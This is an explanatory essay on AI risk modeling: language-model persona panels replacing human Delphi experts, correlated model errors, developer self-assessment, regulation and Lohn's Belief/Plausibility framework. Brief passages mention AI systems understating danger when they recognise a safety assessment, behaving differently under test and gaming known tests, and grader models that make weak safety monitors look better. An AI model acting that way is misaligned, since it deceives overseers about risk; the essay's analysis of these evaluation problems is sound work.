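A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a risk model can need thousands of estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the human experts. They gave one model five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each persona received the same briefing and produced an estimate with reasons. The model also acted as coordinator between rounds.

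Nobody knows the true probability of most cyberattacks, so Lorenz and Fritz checked calibration on a related task. For each of three security benchmarks, including Cybench and BountyBench, they hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

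The ranges were much less reliable than the best estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals.

When they also hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy. Restoring the system names brought most of it back. The panel therefore relied heavily on what the language model had learned in training about particular AI systems. That knowledge is legitimate, but it may not help estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware. Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by how close they are to the real question, and by that ranking a benchmark score is at best a neighbouring subject.

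The comparison with human experts covered three earlier studies:

| Human study | How the language models compared |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI helps an attacker create malware | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, Opus 4.1 by 12.8 |
| SaferAI's ransomware panel | Close on probabilities, further apart on numbers of attackers and attacks |
| Ice sheets and sea-level rise | About half the human median for 2050 with high warming |

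In the malware study, the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, and both language models were closer to the first panel than the second panel was. Agreement with human experts is only modest evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree this much. The ice-sheet study appeared in 2019, before the language models' training ended, so their training data may also have included its results.

In the ransomware study, several personas made the same mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five personas in each language model's panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

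That misreading lowers an estimate by exactly 70%, which is also the largest gap SaferAI found between its personas and the human experts. The match may be a coincidence, but SaferAI could check by reading the personas' reasons. With written reasons for every estimate, an analyst can find such mistakes and rerun the panel within a day or so, which would be difficult with human experts.

Lorenz and Fritz's results are not a fully independent check on SaferAI's approach, because Mario Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber-risk paper and *Scalable Delphi* adapts its personas from that paper.

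### Why many personas may be one source

In the ransomware study, estimates from two personas on the same language model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. Seeing the summary of the first round reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4 points.

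These figures allow a rough estimate of how many independent experts the personas are worth. If the differences reflect errors, and different models make unrelated errors, the correlation between two personas on one model is about 0.75 to 0.8, so five personas are worth about 1.2 independent experts. If different models also share errors, the number is lower.

Replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 points on average. A persona changes the language model's instructions but not its training data, so the personas are more like one engineer writing five reports under different job titles than like five engineers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread within one panel.

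Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An analyst who picks the best model from each of five companies may therefore get especially similar errors.

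Agreement on wrong answers above chance is not surprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The practical question is how much averaging improves the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote did not always select it. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain some of the shortfall.

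*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines how models estimate quantities, which is closer to what a risk panel does. One model's repeated answers to the same question vary independently, so averaging them removes the random variation and leaves the model's typical error on that question. Across 15 small models, these typical errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme cases, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. At that correlation, 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Larger models might behave differently, but the finding by Kim and colleagues about accurate models gives little reason to expect more independence.

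A useful check on SaferAI's eight persona-only risk models would be to repeat the estimates with several unrelated language models and with a small human panel. The human panel would probably add more than more personas would, even if it were no more accurate, because its errors would have different causes.

### Asking AI about the risks of AI

Jackson and colleagues call the use of language models in AI risk assessment circular, because the system making the assessment is the same kind as the system being assessed. If developers generally overlook some ability of language models, the models' training text will omit it, and so will their risk estimates. A more capable system might also recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and give answers that understate the danger.

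SaferAI used a language model to rank BountyBench tasks by difficulty because the benchmark has no reliable measure of it, and one human expert checked part of the ranking. A language model then estimated how much an AI that could solve those tasks would help attackers. The same error about cybersecurity could affect both stages, and the second stage would not expose a mistake made in the first.

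Kim and colleagues measured a related problem by using one language model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The first error would make a weak safety monitor look better than it is, and the second would hide part of a new system's ability.

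A language model can also seem to confirm a published estimate by repeating it. If a model learns from a report that puts a risk at 5% and later produces 5%, the analyst has one source but may think she has two. Intelligence analysts made the same mistake when they used Curveball's identification of components to corroborate his own story. An analyst can avoid this by using models whose training ended before the human study appeared, as Lorenz and Fritz did for their two cybersecurity comparisons.

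Language models can still be useful as experts. They can list possible attack steps, find ambiguous questions and show which pieces of evidence change an estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018 to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, though an estimate that responds to new evidence can still be wrong by a factor of two. Reconvening the original panel for such an update would be expensive.

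### Developers' own judgments

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Their published safety frameworks usually set capability thresholds, such as a model giving meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must take precautions, which may include tighter security or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues point out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" have no numerical definition, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from identical test results.

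These decisions need the same checks as an intelligence report, starting with who produced the evidence. The developer usually runs many of the tests itself and chooses which results to publish. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about selective reporting, models trained to do well on known tests, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. They also wanted standard reporting templates, because outsiders cannot easily compare results from different companies.

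A company may ask its own staff whether a model has crossed a threshold. They know the model better than outsiders do, but they have often seen the same tests, talked to the same colleagues and received shares in the same company. Agreement among twenty employees may provide little more evidence than agreement between two. To assess such a survey, a reader would need to know the exact question, how many people were asked, how many answered, the full range of answers and what happened to dissenters. If managers challenge only the employees who think the model is dangerous, some will withdraw their answers, and the survey will become more reassuring without any new evidence about the model.

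Somebody must also be able to contradict the result. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers often lack access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A reviewer who reads only the developer's summary can find faulty reasoning but cannot tell whether a test was left out. An evaluator who chooses and runs her own tests provides more independent evidence, especially if the developer cannot stop her from publishing the results.

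Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This separation resembles the seismic-hazard procedure, in which the person who argues for a model does not automatically decide how much weight it gets. SaferAI develops risk models and so has an interest in the proposal, but the case for separating the roles does not depend on who makes it.

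### What the rules require and what practitioners dispute

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating and modeling the systemic risks of their most advanced systems. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what they are. A company could therefore use nine experts or five personas and claim to meet the standard. California's SB 53 sets its threshold by the severity of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to such an event but does not state how probable the event must be.

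The 22 workshop participants disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. A detailed model can represent more of the ways one step affects another, but it needs more estimates, many of which would be guesses. Several participants doubted that the available data justified the extra detail. A simple model with wide ranges may reflect the uncertainty more accurately, although it can obscure the most important assumption.

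Participants also disagreed about whom to ask for estimates. Few specialists understand both AI and a field such as virology. Superforecasters can do well on some questions, but nobody has shown that they can judge whether a particular AI ability would help with one technical step of an attack. Some distrusted language models as experts, while others wanted to test them because good human experts are scarce.

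There was more agreement that analysts should build several models of the same risk. If two models with different assumptions give similar results, confidence in those results should increase. Even if their totals differ, both models may rank the same precaution first, which could be enough for someone choosing between precautions. But the models have to differ in their evidence as well as their structure. Two differently designed models that use the same five personas could agree because they share errors.

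Most current models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so participants suggested treating their results as lower bounds. SaferAI's nine models, for example, leave out entirely new kinds of attack. But a model's total is not a reliable lower bound if the model also overstates the risks it includes. SaferAI's models could do this because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response.

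Validating these models is the hardest problem. Analysts can test whether a result changes greatly when they alter an uncertain assumption, but a stable result can still be wrong. For cybercrime, they can also compare a forecast with yearly losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, its builders will have to explain why. Analysts can't make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

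Several of the workshop paper's authors belong to SaferAI, so it is not an independent assessment of SaferAI's work. Its first author co-developed the main rival method it describes, a network of causes designed to show whether a threat has crossed a threshold. The paper is therefore more useful for learning which problems people in the field recognise than for judging which method is best.

### Belief and plausibility

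Andrew Lohn, another of its authors, argues that experts should not have to express great ignorance as a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. She might give several numbers for the next roll:

- One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
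- Two sides definitely do not have one, so up to four might. Their share, 4/6, is the Plausibility.
- One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so she might estimate the probability at 1/3.

To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, Lohn asks an expert for three numbers that add up to 1: C for her certainty that it will happen, N for her certainty that it will not, and I for her ignorance. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I, so the gap between them represents her ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N).

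An expert who gives a 25% probability could mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, in which case she claims to know everything relevant. She could also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case she has almost no evidence either way. Lohn applies this to the 2023 project in which concerned participants and sceptics gave initial median probabilities of 25% and 0.1%. The two groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn infers from the participants' reasons that their Beliefs did differ, but he could not quantify the difference because the organisers had not asked them how much they thought they did not know. He therefore suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

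Those questions would be useful even to someone who rejects the mathematics, which has some odd consequences. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might give C = 0.15, N = 0 and I = 0.85. Lohn's formula then gives a probability of 100%. The formula does not account for how often comparable warnings have come true, which a sensible person would also consider.

Combining experts' estimates can also count shared evidence more than once. If one expert has C = 0.15, another has C = 0.20 and both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. This is reasonable if they have separate evidence. But ten people who had all read the same article and each gave C = 0.15 would reach a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. Lohn recognises this problem and recommends a different rule, similar to averaging, for experts who have assessed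 the same evidence, though the analyst must still find out which experts those are.

The choice of rule also matters when experts conflict. Suppose the same two experts assign their remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe happening. One standard rule discards the conflict and gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Another treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn's main aim is to make experts' ignorance visible. He accepts that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that nobody knows whether people can judge Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability.

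The case for a single number is that decision makers have to compare risks. Murray and colleagues, writing before Lohn's paper appeared, gave the example of aviation, where American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer that reports a Belief near zero and a Plausibility near one has not shown that it meets this limit. Regulators also need common units to decide whether to spend money on preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks or on something else.

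The dam from the earlier examples was worth repairing if the probability of a $100 million disaster was above 2%. If the Belief in a disaster is 1% and the Plausibility is 60%, the repair looks wasteful by the first number and essential by the second. The owner could pay for the repair out of caution or spend less on an inspection, but either way she has to decide how to treat what she does not know. A single probability of 3% would justify the repair, but she might not learn from it that nobody had inspected the foundation.

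An analyst can report a probability for comparisons, along with the range it would cover under other reasonable assumptions and the evidence that would change it most. Which number to use depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious, upper-end estimates for enforcing a safety limit, whereas rough estimates may be enough for ranking precautions. To meet such a limit, a company that wants to release a model would have to show that even the higher estimate is acceptable, so it would have a reason to pay for research that could lower it.
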